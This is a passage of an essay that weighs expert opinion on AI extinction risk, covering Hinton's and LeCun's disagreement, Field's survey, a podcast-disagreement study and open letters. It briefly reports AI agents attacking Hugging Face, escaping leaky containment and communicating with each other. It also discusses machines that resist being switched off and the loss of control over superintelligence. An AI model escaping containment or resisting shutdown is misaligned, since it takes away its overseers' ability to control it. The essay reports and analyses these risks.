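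Hinton and LeCun have also drawn opposite conclusions from the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports Hinton's view that a few years earlier it was science fiction for AI systems to run out of control and learn to communicate with each other, and that this had now happened. LeCun told Forlini that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the barriers meant to contain them were "leaky and horribly designed". He called such incidents "totally preventable".

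If each man's opinion counts equally, with the same ratio of 1.5 as before, LeCun's cancels one of the other two. The three winners' opinions together then move a reader from 10% to 14%, as far as Wiener's did alone. Their opinions also aren't independent, since LeCun worked in Hinton's research group after his doctorate and Bengio later worked with LeCun at Bell Labs.

*The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, considers how far to trust the pioneers. In their favour, they kept working on neural networks through long periods when most researchers preferred other methods, and they turned out to be right. But they may have been right for the wrong reason, since they chose neural networks for their resemblance to brains. They had also written few major papers on the newest systems, and like nearly everyone else they failed to predict how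 fast AI would improve. The writer concludes that they deserve more weight than most sources, but that forecasting AI has "no real experts" like those who predicted what an atomic bomb would do.

In a reply to a comment, the writer mentions that Hinton became concerned about superintelligence when he was trying to design a learning method closer to the brain's and realised that backpropagation, the standard way of training neural networks, was going to work better. No founder could have learned this in 1960, which is the best kind of reason to prefer a living witness.

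Hinton's numbers are much less useful than his reasons. Yudkowsky and Soares cite his "independent personal assessment" that AI has a more than 50% chance of killing everyone. In October 2026 he gave 10% to 20% for human extinction within a few decades. A week later, a headline in *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI* (Alpañés, 2026) quoted him as saying, "I think there's a 1% chance it will destroy us". These figures may be answers to different questions. "Independent" suggests that the first leaves out other people's opinions, and the headline gives no period. But a reader who took the last two at face value would have to lower her estimate at least tenfold within a week.

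Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, had already complained that Hinton's figure was not based on research and was not scientific just because a scientist gave it. He was right, though he has an obvious interest in calming people because AI companies buy his chips. Hinton replied that he was not making a prediction. 凤凰网 reports him saying that nobody would get into a car with a 10% chance of overturning. So he was using the number to say that the danger is serious, and it shouldn't be used in a calculation as if it were a measurement.

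### What do other experts think?

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed a wider group, emailing 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine-learning conference. He estimated that about 10% responded. The final sample of 111 was mainly academics, with about 16% from industry and 9% from AI safety.

Of those who answered, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. The two figures add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both, which is consistent because someone can think a risk deserves attention and still think people exaggerate it. Campaigners could easily quote the 77% as a consensus without mentioning the 43%.

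Field also asked respondents how well they knew ideas from safety research, including instrumental convergence, the tendency of systems with very different goals to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. This is the idea behind Good's machine that arranges not to be turned off. Of the respondents, 21% knew the idea well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name.

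People who knew the idea better were less likely to call the risks overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in their answers. A related question showed a larger gap. Among people familiar with scalable oversight, which covers methods for supervising systems more capable than people, 15% thought we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

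Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the safety literature than from disagreeing with it. If so, many sceptical experts are poor witnesses because they haven't considered the main arguments. But worry could also lead people to read about safety. The safety researchers in the sample, who were both familiar with these ideas and worried, probably account for part of the link between familiarity and worry.

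In an experiment, Field gave each respondent a short passage chosen at random, either one of three warnings about technology or an ordinary news article on AI, and then repeated his questions. The passages changed people's opinions only slightly, and he could not rule out chance as the cause. People can't learn much from a few minutes' reading, but the result gives little support to the idea that sceptics would change their minds if they encountered the arguments.

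In *Why They Disagree*, first released in December 2025, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used three AI models to break Lex Fridman Podcast guests' statements about AI's risks into separate premises. They then paired optimistic guests with pessimistic ones and identified each pair's root disagreements, meaning those that did not depend on any other disagreement.

On existential risk, 40% of root disagreements were about cause and effect, 26% about forecasts, 19% about present facts and 11% about values. LeCun, for example, agreed with the pessimist Roman Yampolskiy that extinction would be unacceptable, but they disagreed about whether AI would improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether well-behaved AI systems could make other systems' failures recoverable.

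Podcast guests are not a representative sample of experts, and people don't always give their real reasons in an interview. But if Koçak and colleagues are right, experience with modern systems gives living experts a smaller advantage over the founders than one might expect. That experience helps most with present facts, which those experts seldom dispute. It should also help with questions about causes, though so far it hasn't led Hinton and LeCun to agree.

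### Is the disagreement itself a bad sign?

In *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a split like the one among the Turing Award winners is a sign of an immature field. They contrast it with the Manhattan Project, where they estimate that roughly 100 out of 100 scientists would have agreed that global thermonuclear war could be a catastrophe.

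Yudkowsky and Soares say that a scientific field's immaturity is usually reassuring, because physicists who are still arguing about the nature of matter can't build a nuclear bomb. They consider AI an exception because companies can train ever more powerful systems without understanding how those systems work inside. They compare this to physicists who somehow grow larger and larger bombs while still arguing about the basic principles.

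The comparison with the Manhattan Project is the weak point. Physicists could agree that a nuclear war would be catastrophic without agreeing on whether there would be one. The equivalent question about AI is whether losing control of a superintelligence would be catastrophic, and LeCun could say yes while thinking it very unlikely to happen. Experts can disagree about the future even in a mature field. For example, engineers who know how car engines work can disagree about how many cars people will drive in 2060.

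This objection defeats only part of the argument. The largest group of root disagreements in the podcast study was about causes, including how advanced AI would behave, and experts in a mature field should agree on much of that. Their failure to agree shows that they don't understand the machines well, but not whether Hinton or LeCun is right. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that disagreement alone does not establish their case.

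### Old witnesses and new ones

The founders' testimony was once useful for showing that serious experts worried about AI. Scott Alexander's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* (2015) recalls that people first dismissed the worry as coming from internet cranks, and later said that no real AI expert shared it. Alexander responded with a list of distinguished living researchers and added Turing and Good at the end. Like other such lists, it combined people who worried that machines would surpass humans with people who only expected it. The roboticist Hans Moravec, for example, predicted this outcome and welcomed it.

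Living experts have stated their own worries about AI, so Turing's aren't needed to show that experts worry now. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘We’re creating alien beings’* that Hinton joined 400 scientists in October 2026 in calling for an international body to contain AI. In July of that year, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), in which they asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI research. The signatories included Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* gives the first-day total, and the software developer Simon Willison later recorded 1,324.

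The signatories wrote that there was "a real risk" of AI development accelerating beyond people's ability to understand or control it. But they did not mention extinction, and they asked for the means to slow development rather than for a slowdown. Fortune (2026) called the wording "notably careful and slightly vague". Some signatories added comments, mainly about cyberattacks or competition between countries. So we can learn less from a signature than from a statement like Hinton's, and little from the total number of signatures without knowing how many colleagues read the letter and declined to sign.

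| | Founders such as Turing and Wiener | Living experts |
|---|---|---|
| Experience of modern systems | None | Often extensive |
| Stake in today's industry | None | Often a salary, shares or a reputation |
| Influence on each other | Some | Heavy, through shared laboratories and employers |
| Can answer new objections | No | Yes |

Living experts can have interests in playing down AI risk as well as in raising alarm. Employees who warn about their own products may be inviting regulation that costs them money, although a slowdown that bound every company would let the leaders keep their lead. LeCun says many people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push", but readers could make the same complaint about him, since he has started an AI company.

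Michael I. Jordan, a prominent machine-learning researcher who calls superintelligence science fiction, puts more emphasis on influence. In *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, an interview with Cerf (2026), he describes the worried staff of AI companies as naive 25-year-olds, many of them not really engineers, who live in a world where this kind of talk is common. He adds that those who resign in protest already have their stock options. His description may fit some employees, but not the chief scientists who signed the letter.

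The founders' views can still help to test Jordan's explanation. Wiener reached a similar worry in 1960, outside Silicon Valley and without stock options, so people can reach it without either influence. This slightly favours the living experts, because it makes their surroundings a less complete explanation of what they believe.

But present-day experts have also inherited ideas from the founders. Leo Gao of OpenAI, commenting on the letter, warned of "an intelligence explosion" that would be like "a runaway nuclear chain reaction". The first phrase is Good's, and Turing compared minds to atomic piles in 1950. If Gao's worry rests partly on Good's argument, a reader who counts Good and Gao as separate witnesses is again counting some of the same reasons twice.

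### Should people trust those who were right before?

In *The AI people have been right a lot*, the journalist Dylan Matthews (2026) proposes using people's track records to decide whose testimony to trust. In 2015 he attended a conference of effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers. He was dismayed to find them preoccupied with AI, and wrote an article criticising this as speculation about a technology that didn't exist. He now thinks he was plainly wrong, and that people who predicted powerful AI and its dangers more than a decade ago have earned much more trust.

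Matthews gives some recent evidence. Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, who came out of the same community, made predictions in late 2024 about AI in 2025 that he calls very accurate, though they greatly underestimated how much AI companies would earn. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 report, which many people thought wild, projected $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure for 2026. Matthews puts the likely figure at $650 billion to $700 billion.

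Matthews calls his rule "a blunt heuristic" and says that members of the community disagree a great deal with one another. He also works for an organisation with close ties to the community, formerly called Open Philanthropy. He may remember successful forecasters more readily than unsuccessful ones. He mentions one group of earlier futurists with a poor record, the Extropians.

Even in a fair count, these successes would mostly be about how fast AI would improve and how much people would spend on it. They are a good reason to listen when the same people say that a more capable machine is coming, but much weaker evidence about whether it will escape control. LeCun was also right about neural networks decades before most of his colleagues, and he thinks such a machine will stay under control.
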